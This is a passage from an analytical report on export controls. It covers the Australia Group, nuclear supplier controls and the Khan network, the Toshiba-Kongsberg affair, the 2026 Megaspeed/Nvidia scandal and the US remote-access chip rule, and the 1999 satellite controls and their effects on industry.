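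Within weeks, several governments began to require licenses for exports of such chemicals. Each made its own list, so an Iraqi buyer refused in one country could try a neighboring one where the same chemical was still freely available. Australia proposed that the exporters compare their rules, and 15 countries met in Brussels in June 1985. In *40th Anniversary of the Australia Group* (2025), Wong, Australia's foreign minister, ties the meeting directly to Iraq's attacks.

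The Australia Group at first controlled only a few chemicals. In the early 1990s it added production equipment, and then biological agents and the machines for growing them. Its chemical list now has more than 60 entries. The United States takes its 20-liter threshold for controlling fermenters from one of the group's equipment lists. The group has grown to 42 countries, including India, which joined in 2018, and the European Union.

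The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty that took effect in 1997, bans chemical weapons entirely. An international organization in The Hague inspects its members' chemical plants and the destruction of their stockpiles. The Australia Group is an informal arrangement on exports, but its lists cover more chemicals than the treaty's and also include equipment. Some developing countries have long argued that states that join the treaty and accept inspections should not face extra trade barriers. The group's members see export licensing as a way to meet their treaty duty not to help anyone make chemical weapons.

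The group was formed too late to stop Iraq, which already had its chemical weapons factories. In March 1988, almost three years after the Brussels meeting, Iraqi aircraft attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja with chemical weapons and killed thousands of people. Syria also built up a large arsenal. The British government admitted in 2014 that British companies had sold Syria a chemical used to make sarin, with several hundred tons sold in 1983 and a similar amount in 1985, the year the group was founded. Later controls probably made such purchases slower and more expensive, but they did not prevent Syria from gassing its own people in 2013.

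### Do supply controls stop determined states?

Nuclear programs provide better evidence on this question because researchers have documented nearly all of them. Hymans, in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, counts 17 serious attempts to build a nuclear weapon. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began later had succeeded by the time he wrote, and those took about 17 years on average.

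Hymans attributes this pattern mostly to bad management, although effective export controls would also produce it. He points out that the slowdown was already visible in the 1970s and 1980s, while controls and inspections were weak until the early 1990s. Most later attempts were in countries whose rulers interfered in technical decisions and promoted people for loyalty over competence. Iraq spent about a billion dollars over nearly a decade without producing any highly enriched uranium. A lack of money does not explain the failures either, since the countries that failed were richer on average than those that succeeded.

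Seventeen cases are too few to separate the two explanations cleanly, and they can also work together. Hymans himself describes Iraq's program as dependent on unreliable foreign suppliers that exploited it. Export controls should hurt a program most when it is badly managed and cannot make its own parts.

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, the nuclear scientist R. Scott Kemp (2014) attacks supply controls more directly. He examines the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries, along with once-secret American and British government studies, and concludes that almost any state could build a basic centrifuge of 1960s design without foreign help or materials that exporters can control. The tools it requires were advanced in the 1950s, but ordinary industry has since surpassed them. A centrifuge plant is also very hard to detect, so a government could make weapons material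 in secret without buying anything that would alert a licensing officer.

In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp says that the technical barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s. More than a dozen countries, including Italy and Sweden, developed centrifuges independently, and most did not build a weapon. He infers that they held back for political reasons, and recommends addressing the security fears and desire for status that lead governments to want a bomb. He makes an exception for states that struggle to manage a research program, namely Libya and possibly Iraq, where he accepts that technology controls can add to the difficulty.

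Kemp's cases show what a competent state can do if it puts in the effort, but they are weaker evidence of what governments seeking a weapon did. Pakistan, Iran, Libya and North Korea all relied on foreign centrifuge designs or parts, even though the technical barrier had supposedly fallen. exportcontrols.info's *Preventing Illegal Exports* finds that enrichment programs have generally needed more foreign help than plutonium separation has. Governments may have bought technology because buying was faster, or because they lacked the organization to develop it themselves. In either case, blocking the purchases should have delayed them.

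His argument is strongest as a forecast. A control on a fixed technology becomes less effective as industry advances, because more countries learn to make the item and more buyers learn to do without it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group partly accepts this, since its technical experts discuss removing items that have become too widely available to control. A determined and well-run state can probably get around supply controls eventually. The available evidence cannot show how many years the controls delay such a state, and the delay is useful only if other governments use it to change the state's mind.

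### The Khan network and Resolution 1540

In the late 1980s Khan began selling the technology he had acquired for Pakistan. His network supplied centrifuge designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A discussion summarized by the Carnegie Endowment (2010) suggests that someone senior in Pakistan approved the transfers to North Korea, but not those to Libya or most of those to Iran.

Khan's network exploited the main assumption behind a supplier regime, that the important suppliers belong to it. In October 2003, American and allied officials intercepted a ship, the *BBC China*, carrying thousands of centrifuge parts to Libya. A factory in Malaysia had made the parts, and traders had shipped them through Dubai. Neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group or had a comprehensive export control law. Khan's partners included European engineers who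 knew what members' licensing officers looked for, and they moved the work to places without those checks.

Libya gave up its program two months later. It had bought much of what it needed but had never managed to run an enrichment plant, which fits Kemp's view that some states are held back by their own institutions. The seizure depended on intelligence agencies that had penetrated the network, rather than on a license application.

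The UN Security Council responded in April 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires every country to have laws that prevent terrorists and other non-state groups from obtaining nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Countries must also control the export of related goods and their passage through ports. The resolution made export controls a legal duty for countries that no supplier group had invited to join.

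Countries were slow to comply. Malaysia, for example, did not pass its Strategic Trade Act until 2010. But many smaller economies have since adopted the supplier groups' lists, often by copying the European Union's regulation, which combines the lists. Reitmann writes that some of the world's largest shipping hubs, though outside the groups, have become models of how to apply export controls.

The resolution leaves each government to decide what counts as an adequate control, and it does little about governments that smuggle. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Outlawing State Sponsored Nuclear Procurement Programs* (2016) points out that illicit purchasing by states was crucial to the Iranian and North Korean programs. The Security Council had never treated such purchasing as an offense in its own right. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon two years after the resolution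 and has tested five more since.

### Both groups in 2025 and 2026

The Nuclear Suppliers Group still updates its lists. Tropepi (2026), in *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi*, told the NPT review conference in May 2026 that members had agreed on changes after their meetings in 2023, 2024 and 2025. The conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row, according to Wired-Gov's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). Russian and American technical experts can apparently still agree on specifications for items such as pumps, even when their diplomats agree on little.

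Members find it harder to agree on political questions. Because Russia and China belong, the group includes most of the world's main nuclear exporters, but the consensus rule also lets either country block a decision. Members have argued for years about admitting India without reaching a decision. They also haven't agreed to share their records of denied exports with the IAEA, which wants the records to help it spot secret nuclear programs.

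The more serious problem is that members now tell one another less. Reitmann reports that this has happened as tensions have grown, because governments do not want to give sensitive intelligence to rivals. If Germany no longer reports a suspicious buyer, or reports that it refused a license without saying why, the buyer has a better chance of getting the goods from another country. The lists could stay current for years while members shared less and less, and outsiders would struggle to notice because the meetings are confidential.

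The Australia Group also works by consensus, but neither Russia nor China is a member, so neither could block the statement from its June 2026 plenary. The statement condemned the use of riot control agents against Ukrainian troops and discussed Russia as a proliferation concern alongside Iran and North Korea. At the plenary, members also updated their control lists and welcomed Albania and Montenegro, which had promised in 2025 to follow the group's rules without joining.

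The drawback of this easier agreement is that two large chemical producers remain outside the group. Russia has allegedly used chloropicrin, a choking agent that farmers also use to fumigate soil, on the battlefield in Ukraine. The group called on all countries to control exports of chloropicrin strictly, but only its members have agreed to coordinate their licensing.

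## Scandals over broken controls: Toshiba in 1987 and Nvidia in 2026

India's nuclear test and Iraq's chemical attacks exposed dangers that export rules did not cover. Governments often react faster when an incident reveals that a company broke or got around an existing rule. Japan passed a stricter export law about six months after the Toshiba Machine affair became public in March 1987. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a new rule on AI chips four days after Nvidia's chief executive resigned over his ties to a businesswoman whose former company may have passed chips to China.

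### Why a breach leads to quick tightening

After a company breaches export controls, much of the work needed to make a new rule is already done. Lawmakers have decided that the goods are dangerous, an agency has the staff and legal powers to control them, and most people will accept that the company's cheating caused the problem. The obvious responses, such as longer prison terms, only require amending an existing law. The agency also has reason to act quickly, because critics are asking how it missed the breach.

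But this explanation can be too convenient. A broken control looks worth strengthening even if the buyer would have managed without the goods. People also direct their anger at one company, though others may have made similar sales.

### What Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg sold

In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba, agreed to sell the Soviet Union four nine-axis milling machines for about $17 million. The machines, which were large enough to cut ship propellers, went to a shipyard in Leningrad in 1982 and 1983. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, supplied the computer controllers that guided the cutting heads.

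CoCom's rules forbade selling such machines if they could cut along more than two axes at once. Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that it was exporting a two-axis model, and Kongsberg misdescribed its controllers to Norwegian officials.

CoCom had no inspectors of its own. It learned of the sale in December 1985, when a former employee of a Japanese trading company involved in the deal wrote to CoCom's Paris office. The Japanese trade ministry questioned Toshiba Machine and accepted its denial. American officials gathered more evidence and pressed both governments, and the story reached the American press in March 1987. By then the Soviet shipyard had owned the first machines for about four years.

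The delay also weakened the prosecution. Japan's three-year limit for bringing charges had expired for the milling machine exports, so prosecutors relied on later exports of parts and software. Two Toshiba Machine executives received suspended sentences, and the company paid a fine of 2 million yen, about $16,000.

### Sanctions and stricter laws

On June 30, 1987, the US Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban imports from Toshiba and Kongsberg. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned the next day, and members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. Congress was already angry about the trade deficit with Japan and was working on a large trade bill, to which the senators attached the ban.

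The final law, in August 1988, was much milder. It banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading subsidiary for three years. The parent companies lost only the right to sell to the US government for the same period, with exceptions for existing contracts and military needs. In the intervening year, American companies that depended on Toshiba's components had lobbied against the broader ban, which would have cut off more than $2 billion of trade a year. The law also provided for similar sanctions against foreign companies that later broke CoCom's rules.

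Japan amended its foreign trade law in September 1987. The amendment raised the maximum prison term from three years to five and the maximum export ban on offenders from one year to three. The trade ministry hired more licensing staff, and in 1989 Japanese industry set up a center, still operating today, to help companies check their exports. Norway passed a new export control law in December 1987.

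CoCom's members met in January 1988 and agreed to enforce their rules more strictly while shortening the list of controlled goods. CoCom still relied on each government to investigate its own companies, which had failed in 1985. It closed in 1994 because the Cold War had ended, so its later history is weak evidence of whether the reforms worked. Japan's tougher law is a better example of a lasting reform, since it did not depend on CoCom or on the Soviet Union remaining a threat.

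### Did the machines make Soviet submarines quieter?

The US Navy tracked Soviet submarines mainly by sound. In the 1980s new Soviet submarines became much quieter, and American officials partly blamed the machine tools. A fast propeller makes noise when bubbles form and collapse on its blades, and more precisely cut blades can turn faster before bubbles form. By one widely quoted estimate, regaining the American advantage would cost $30 billion.

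The dates do not support the strongest version of this claim. The Victor III, an attack submarine much quieter than its predecessors, entered service in 1978, four years before the first machine arrived. The Soviet Union launched the first Akula, the class that most worried the US Navy, in July 1984. The Akula's designers must have planned most of its quieting before anyone in Leningrad could have used the machines. The machines may, however, have cut propellers for later submarines.

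Soviet leaders also had help from John Walker, an American naval communications specialist who sold them secrets from the late 1960s until his arrest in 1985. They learned from these secrets how easily the Americans could follow their submarines. Propellers are also only one source of submarine noise. Pumps, turbines and gears send vibrations through the hull, and Soviet engineers reduced these by mounting machinery on cushioned platforms, which did not require a nine-axis milling machine.

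Norwegian police found that companies from other CoCom countries, including France, had also sold the Soviet Union advanced machine tools with Kongsberg controllers since the 1970s. The Toshiba machines probably helped Soviet shipyards produce good propellers faster and more consistently, but no public evidence shows how much of any reduction in noise was due to them. The sale was illegal whatever its effect, but the uncertainty matters for the punishment, because senators who wanted to ban all of Toshiba from the American market were relying on the largest estimates of the damage.

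### The allegations about Megaspeed

Megaspeed International is a Singapore company that rents out computing power from Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers, including to Chinese customers. The Associated Press's *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe* (2026) traces the company to the overseas arm of a Chinese video game developer. Megaspeed's assets grew about 90-fold during 2024, to almost $3 billion. Its chief executive was Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman.

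American officials had been looking into Megaspeed for two years before the scandal. According to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, cited in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list and American agents inspected the company in Singapore. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

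Singapore's police had started their own inquiry in February 2025. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), the companies under investigation bought servers and sent them through Singapore to Malaysia. The police investigated whether the servers had then gone somewhere else, contrary to the companies' declarations. They held Alice Huang's passport for eight months but concluded in February 2026 that they had too little evidence to show she had committed an offense over the declarations. They did find that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role, so they warned her and barred her from returning. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

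The more serious claims remain allegations. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports that Alice Huang helped arrange $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. A headline in The Information puts the resulting chip sales to China at more than $7 billion. Even if the $12 billion figure is right, it does not measure smuggling, since it could include legal sales. An American exporter could sell chips to a Singaporean company for use in Malaysia without a license, unless the company had a Chinese parent or the exporter knew the chips would go on to China.

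Megaspeed says its business is lawful and has hired outside lawyers to investigate. Malaysia's trade ministry denied that it had cleared the company and said it was checking for illegal re-exports (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*).

Nvidia announced on November 12, 2026 that its co-founder Jensen Huang was stepping down as chief executive. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that he had admitted an affair with Alice Huang. The *New York Times* had reported that some US officials believed she was a Chinese spy, but the attorney general said the same day that the Justice Department had reached no conclusion. China called the claims unsubstantiated. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he cared less about whether she was a spy than whether Nvidia had pressed for illicit sales to raise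 revenue. The Justice Department's public statement did not accuse Nvidia of wrongdoing.

### What the November 2026 rule covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security released its remote access rule on November 16. Press summaries differ on what it does. Johnson describes new restrictions on data centers in countries under a US arms embargo, while AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) describes a rule that treats remote access as an export. ABC News reported that the rule took effect immediately.

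The text differs from all three. The Bureau of Industry and Security applies the license requirement to data centers "wherever located" if they will supply large amounts of computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule still controls the chip rather than the act of renting it out, and it took effect when it was published on November 19.

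The limit works out to about 760 H200 chips, so a data center in Germany that plans to rent 2,000 of them to a Chinese company's local subsidiary needs a license, but one that rents out 500 does not. The rule also applies if the operator takes on such customers after the chips arrive. It does not appear to cover a data center inside the United States, because nobody has exported the chips. The bureau will decide applications case by case, and it exempts commercial recommendation systems such as those used by online shops.

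The separate license requirement for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil applies regardless of who the customers are. A Malaysian company that wants chips to serve only Malaysian hospitals now needs a license, while an American company building next door does not, as long as the exporter files the required reports.

Data centers that already served the restricted customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". The bureau's main threat is to withhold future shipments, because it has limited control over chips that have already left the country. Shipments already on their way on November 19 can arrive until December 21.

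The rule also makes it harder for chip factories to treat a powerful chip as uncontrolled when its designer comes from a country subject to license requirements. This is meant to stop Chinese companies from designing their own AI chips and having them made abroad.

### Did the scandal cause the rule?

The rule is 132 pages long, too long for officials to have written from scratch in four days. Before its release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the department was already completing the rule and that it could help the department answer its critics.

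Congress had been working on the same problem for longer. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill by Representative Michael Lawler, would let the Commerce Department control foreigners' use of American chips through the cloud as well as exports of the chips. The House passed one version in 2024, which died in the Senate, and another in January 2026. That month, the Commerce Department's new terms for selling H200s to China (Federal Register, 2026) required buyers to screen out unauthorized remote users.

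The more recent pressure began in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that scored nearly as well as the latest American systems. A White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining banned Nvidia chips illegally and of using others remotely through Thailand. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the bureau's enforcement staff began a review a few days later, listing the countries where Chinese companies rented chips. As with the claim about Soviet submarines, the accusation doesn't establish how much the controlled goods contributed, because a good model also depends on its developers' methods and data.

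But a government can hold a draft rule for years without issuing it. Stanciuc also reports that the Commerce Department had shelved earlier drafts, including one that would have restricted sales to Malaysia and Thailand. The administration was trying to preserve a fragile trade truce with China. When Bessent accused the department of acting too slowly against Megaspeed, President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have wanted to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. After the resignation, delay also became politically damaging.

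Chinese companies expected the scandal to have this effect. The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), citing three unnamed people, reports that they tried to reserve chips abroad on November 12 because they feared new restrictions.

The scandal may also have changed who controlled the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. According to Stan, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen that happen with one of the bureau's rules. The law firm Morrison Foerster found that companies had expected only some of the changes.

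The scandal therefore probably explains why the rule came out in November, and it may have ended a deadlock that would otherwise have lasted well into 2027. There is much less evidence that it shaped the main restriction on remote access, which Congress and the bureau had been considering since long before the scandal. A draft from October would help settle this question, especially if it already named the same five countries.

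### The case for the rule and the doubts about it

The best argument for the rule is that a model a Chinese company trains on rented chips in Malaysia is no different from one it trains on chips at home. The bureau argues that such a model could help design weapons or run cyberattacks wherever the chips are. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chair, Representative John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule as closing a gap that China had exploited for years. Large data centers are also easier to watch than smuggled chips, because they stay in one place and their owners usually want to buy more chips later.

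But the Megaspeed allegations are mainly about chips physically reaching China, which was already illegal. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI, or roughly a million H200-class chips. If the true figure is even half that, enforcing the old rules may matter more than restricting rentals. The licenses for the five countries address smuggling more directly, because officials can ask about the buyer before the chips leave.

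Officials will still have to find out who the buyer is. Under the rule, exporters and data centers are expected to uncover any direct or indirect Chinese ownership of their customers. Megaspeed's shares passed to a company in the British Virgin Islands and then to an entity owned by a Singaporean businessman. Alice Huang had left the board by November 2023, yet Singapore's police identified her as one of the people who controlled the company in 2025. The police, who have much more power than a data center's compliance department, could question her and hold her passport but still could not prove where the servers had gone.

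Enforcement also depends on foreign governments. Singapore says it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, although it prosecutes companies that lie to get around them. It also complains that its police got little help from Supermicro, the American company that supplied servers in the case, and limited results from repeated requests to the US Justice Department. Under the new rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and tighter chip licensing. These penalties could persuade them to cooperate, but the rule offers them nothing in return, whereas a supplier regime lets its members help write the list of controlled goods.

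The choice of countries is harder to assess because the bureau says in its summary only that the five present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Megaspeed and Kimi K3 allegations involve Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, but they do not explain why Brazil is on the list. Smugglers can move to a sixth country, as A. Q. Khan's suppliers moved to Malaysia and Dubai. The commerce secretary can add countries to the list, but would probably do so only after chips had started to flow through them. The exemption for American companies gives them an advantage over local competitors, which may make the five governments less willing to help.

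The rule's legal basis may be weak in places. The bureau's powers center on the movement of goods, which is why Lawler wanted Congress to extend them. The rule avoids some of this difficulty by controlling the chips according to their later use. But it also makes claims about the legality of earlier data center deals with Chinese customers, and Morrison Foerster calls those claims contestable. The Remote Access Security Act would give the controls a firmer legal basis, but the Senate has not passed it.

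SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers had delayed or cancelled by December 5, less than three weeks after the rule took effect. Some of that is presumably the rule's intended effect, since it would include Chinese companies losing access to chips. The rest may be Southeast Asian and Brazilian projects that have no Chinese customers and are waiting for a license.

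## Controls by one country alone: American satellites after a 1996 launch failure

The United States wrote the November 2026 chip rule alone, so the rule's effect depends partly on what buyers can get from other countries. Commercial satellites are a well-documented example of this problem. After American engineers helped China find out why one of its rockets had crashed, the United States began in 1999 to license every commercial satellite and satellite part as if it were a weapon. No other country with a space industry did the same. In 2013 Congress allowed most of the change to be reversed, but it kept American satellites off Chinese rockets.

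### How a control can create foreign competitors

A control can increase foreign availability. Suppose a French company builds communications satellites with batteries from a supplier in California. A new rule requires a US license for each battery, and another when the French company sells the finished satellite abroad. The US government nearly always grants the licenses but takes three months to do so. The French company therefore cannot promise its customers a delivery date, so it pays a German firm to develop a battery instead.

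The Californian firm loses the sale and the profit that would have paid for its next design. The German firm gains both. A few years later the French company has stopped using American parts and can sell its satellites to anyone, including the country the rule was aimed at. The US government then has less influence over those satellites than it had before the rule.

This does not always happen, because the German firm may fail to make a good enough battery, or Germany may adopt the same rule. Much depends on how far behind the foreign firms are when the control begins. The same reasoning applies to services, including the two Anthropic models that the June 2026 order barred foreign nationals from using.

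### The crash and the review

Before dawn on February 15, 1996, a Chinese Long March 3B rocket on its first flight tilted as it left the launch tower at Xichang, flew into a hillside village and exploded. It was carrying Intelsat 708, a communications satellite made by the American company Loral. Chinese officials at first reported six deaths. Lamb (2005), in *Satellites, Security, and Scandal*, puts the number of villagers killed or injured at more than a hundred.

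Long March rockets had already destroyed two satellites made by Hughes, another American company, in 1992 and 1995. Chinese investigators blamed the new failure on a bad solder joint in the guidance system, but insurers did not accept this and demanded an outside review. A Loral executive chaired a committee that included engineers from Loral, Hughes and European companies. The committee proposed other possible causes, and in May 1996 Loral employees faxed its preliminary report to the Chinese launch company. Chinese tests that summer confirmed one of the causes the committee had proposed.

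The American companies had no license to give this advice. A Defense Department official learned of the committee from a trade newspaper and called Loral to ask about it.

The advice was sensitive because a rocket that carries satellites works much like a missile that carries warheads. In 1998 a team from several agencies concluded that the advice could make Chinese rockets more reliable. The team worried most that China had seen how Western engineers diagnose a failure, which could also help its missile program. Lamb reviewed the investigations and reported that most found no material damage to national security. Both conclusions could be right, since nobody could measure how much a better way of diagnosing failures would help Chinese missile engineers.

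### From scandal to statute

When the rocket crashed, the Clinton administration was moving the last commercial satellites from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's dual-use list, which it finished doing that November. The crash became a political scandal only in April 1998, when the *New York Times* reported that a grand jury was investigating Loral and Hughes. Loral's chairman had been the largest personal donor to the Democratic Party in the 1996 campaign. Two months before the article, President Clinton had allowed Loral to send China another satellite, over the objections of Justice Department prosecutors.

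House Speaker Newt Gingrich announced plans for a committee to study satellite exports to China, and the next day the House voted to prohibit them. In September, negotiators from both chambers added a provision to the annual defense bill that returned all commercial satellites to the munitions list. Clinton opposed the provision but signed the bill on October 17, 1998, while the House was considering his impeachment. The transfer took effect on March 15, 1999.

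Lamb credits this law to an alliance of convenience between critics of China, State Department officials who wanted their authority back, and Republicans who were fighting Clinton on several issues. Their proposal was also easy to draft, because it mostly reversed a transfer made two years earlier. Gingrich's committee, chaired by Representative Christopher Cox, often gets the credit, and the Air Force Research Laboratory and Department of Commerce's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) attributes the return of authority to the State Department to the committee's report. But that report, the House Select Committee's *U.S. National Security and Military/Commercial Concerns with the People's Republic of China* (1999), is dated January 3, 1999, eleven weeks after Clinton signed the law, and the public could not read it until May.

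The law covered more than its drafters had intended. Chao (2009), who co-chaired a review of the controls, told Congress that once a satellite was legally a munition, so was every part of it, down to a simple bolt. The law also removed the president's power to take satellites off the munitions list. When a company launched a satellite from a country that was not a close ally, the Defense Department had to monitor the company's technical exchanges at the company's expense.

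The Justice Department filed no criminal charges, but the State Department pursued civil cases. Loral settled in January 2002 for $20 million, including $6 million to spend on its own compliance. Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled in March 2003 for $32 million, of which $20 million went to the government.

### What happened to American satellite makers

The 2007 study by the Air Force laboratory and the Commerce Department offers the most detailed evidence on the effects of the controls. The Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to 274 space companies and business units and received 202 replies. The researchers combined the replies with launch records and industry revenue figures, and found that the American share of the market had fallen on every measure they used.

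| US share of | Before the change | 1999–2001 | 2002–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite manufacturing revenue | 63% (1996–1998) | 52% | 42% |
| All commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–1998) | 79% | 65% |
| Those in geosynchronous orbit | 72% (1994–1998) | 66% | 62% |

Satellites in geosynchronous orbit circle the Earth once a day. They are large and expensive, so the researchers considered them the better guide to how competitive a manufacturer was.

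The State Department refused fewer than 1% of the companies' applications from 2003 to 2006, so delay was the greater problem. A company needed an agreement from the department before it could hold technical discussions with a foreign customer. The average wait for one rose from 52 days in 2003 to 106 in 2006. Companies said licensing problems cost them $2.35 billion in sales over the four years. That was about a sixth of their foreign sales but only about 1% of their total revenue, because most of their customers were American.

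The estimate of lost sales may be too high, because the companies had an interest in looser rules and nobody can check a sale that did not take place. But it also leaves out foreign customers who never asked for an American bid. Compliance cost the industry another $49 million a year. The smallest suppliers spent nearly 8% of their foreign sales on it, while the largest companies spent about 1%.

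The study also found evidence that foreign products were replacing American ones. More than a third of the companies said they had been affected by "ITAR-free" products, which avoid components covered by the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the State Department's rules for items on the munitions list. One European manufacturer had redesigned its star tracker, a sensor that measures which way a spacecraft is pointing, to replace American components with French ones. American companies also said that the European Space Agency was paying to develop such products.

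The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier* describes a satellite that the European operator Eutelsat ordered without any American parts, so the US munitions rules did not apply to it. Eutelsat booked a Long March launch for 2010, at a price perhaps 40% below what Western launch companies charged.

There is less evidence that lost sales left American companies short of money for research. Their research spending grew by about 8% a year from 2003 to 2006. American manufacturers had introduced no new basic satellite design since 1999, while European ones had introduced three in five years. But European governments also invested directly in their companies' commercial satellites.

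### Other explanations for the lost share

The timing casts some doubt on how much of the decline the 1999 law caused. Satellites take several years to build, so many of those launched from 1999 to 2001 were ordered before the law took effect. Yet six points of the ten-point fall in the geosynchronous share had occurred by 2001. The "before" period also includes 1994 and 1995, when the State Department still licensed many commercial satellites and American companies were doing well.

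The larger fall, from 84% to 65%, is partly due to two American projects of the late 1990s, Iridium and Globalstar. They launched large numbers of small communications satellites, mostly from American suppliers, so the American share was bound to drop when they finished. The telecommunications industry then slumped, and Lamb reports that customers ordered only four commercial satellites worldwide in 2002. But a slump hurts every manufacturer, so it explains lost revenue better than lost share.

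Exchange rates also favored European companies, and European governments preferred to buy from their own suppliers. In the 2007 survey, such preferences made up 16% of the barriers that companies reported in foreign markets, compared with 58% for US export controls.

The controls probably cost American companies business, especially small suppliers of parts that a foreign firm could copy, but nobody has shown how much. Congress moved all kinds of satellite parts out from under the Commerce Department, so researchers couldn't compare sales of parts that moved with sales of parts that stayed.

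### Why the reversal took fourteen years

Because the 1998 law had taken the decision away from the president, only Congress could reverse that decision. Bills to return communications satellites to the Commerce Department failed in 2000 and 2001. A later, narrower proposal to let companies send marketing information to close allies without a license also failed. In 2008 the House passed two bills that called for reviews of the controls, but neither review provision became law, according to the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Impacts of U.S. Export Control Policies on Science and Technology Activities* (2009).

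Lamb notes that the satellite industry was small and divided, and that its parent companies depended on Pentagon contracts, which discouraged open opposition. Critics of China cared more about the issue and had a simpler argument, since voters could easily grasp the danger of helping China's missile program but not the long-term harm to American suppliers.

A working group at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, reviewed the controls in 2007 and early 2008. The group judged the controls by their effect on national security and concluded that they had not prevented other countries from developing space technology. Young (2009), another of its chairs, told Congress that they had even motivated India to build up its own space program. But the group included space company executives and relied partly on the 2007 survey, so its conclusion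 is not fully independent support for the survey's findings.

Congress then asked the Defense and State Departments to assess the risk of loosening the rules. Both departments had good reasons to prefer strict controls, which made their findings more credible. Their *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) found that the United States was the only spacefaring country to treat all commercial satellites as munitions. In 2011 the Defense Department reviewed 1,935 license applications for satellite parts going to 36 friendly countries. It approved 95.7% of them without conditions, and only 0.3%, or about six, were denied or returned for lack of information.

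The departments recommended moving ordinary communications satellites and less capable imaging satellites to the dual-use list, while still refusing nearly all exports to China. The House passed a defense bill with a satellite provision in May 2012, though The Space Review reported that some in the industry still doubted reform would succeed that year. The final act, signed in January 2013, gave the president back his authority but banned exporting satellites to China or launching them there without a presidential waiver. New rules in 2014 moved most commercial satellites and their parts to the Commerce Department. Keeping the ban on China probably helped the bill pass, because members could support sales to France without appearing to support sales to China.

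The number of American commercial satellites in orbit rose from 286 in 2016 to 4,741 in 2023, according to *Dual-Use Export Classifications* (Green, 2025). This is poor evidence that the reform helped exporters, because most of the new satellites belong to SpaceX, which built them for its own internet network.

An older law also bars American satellites from Chinese rockets unless the president grants a waiver. Congress passed it after the Chinese government killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. The law did not depend on which department issued the licenses, so the reform did not change it. But it did not stop companies from selling parts for foreign satellites that China would launch. Under the usual dual-use rules, a foreign product with less than 25% American content by value can often be re-exported without a US license. The departments proposed to drop that allowance for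 China, so that a European satellite with a single specially designed American connector would still need a license, which officials would normally refuse.

### What China lost

If the controls were meant to keep satellites and launch revenue from China, they should be judged on that rather than on American market share, and they had some success. Chao noted that Congress had clearly said security should outrank economics. In 1999 the administration refused to let Hughes send China a satellite, and then blocked a Loral satellite that Clinton had cleared the year before. The Loral satellite was still on the ground when Lamb wrote in 2005. China's launch company also lost access to any foreign satellite with controlled American parts, unless Washington agreed. It still found other customers, including Venezuela, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences counted 15 commercial launches from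 2002 to early 2009.

*Decoupling in Strategic Technologies*, from Georgetown University's CSET, concludes that controls on satellite technology slowed rivals but did not stop them. The controls worked best while a few countries dominated supply, and became much less effective as the technology spread. As with the nuclear controls, the length of the delay is unknown. Pollpeter (2023) attributes China's progress in space and missiles to Russian help, long-term planning, ample funding and a better-educated workforce, none of which US export licensing could control. China now offers satellite services and launches to other countries, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *The Final Frontier* (2025).

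Most objections to the 1999 rule concern sales to friendly countries, while the arguments for it concern China. A ban aimed only at China could have kept most of the security benefit without making a California supplier wait to sell a battery to France. Congress chose something close to this in 2013. Even a narrow ban discourages some sales to friendly countries, however, because a European company that wants a cheap Chinese launch still has a reason to avoid American parts.

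## Controls on research and software: pathogens, published papers and hacking tools

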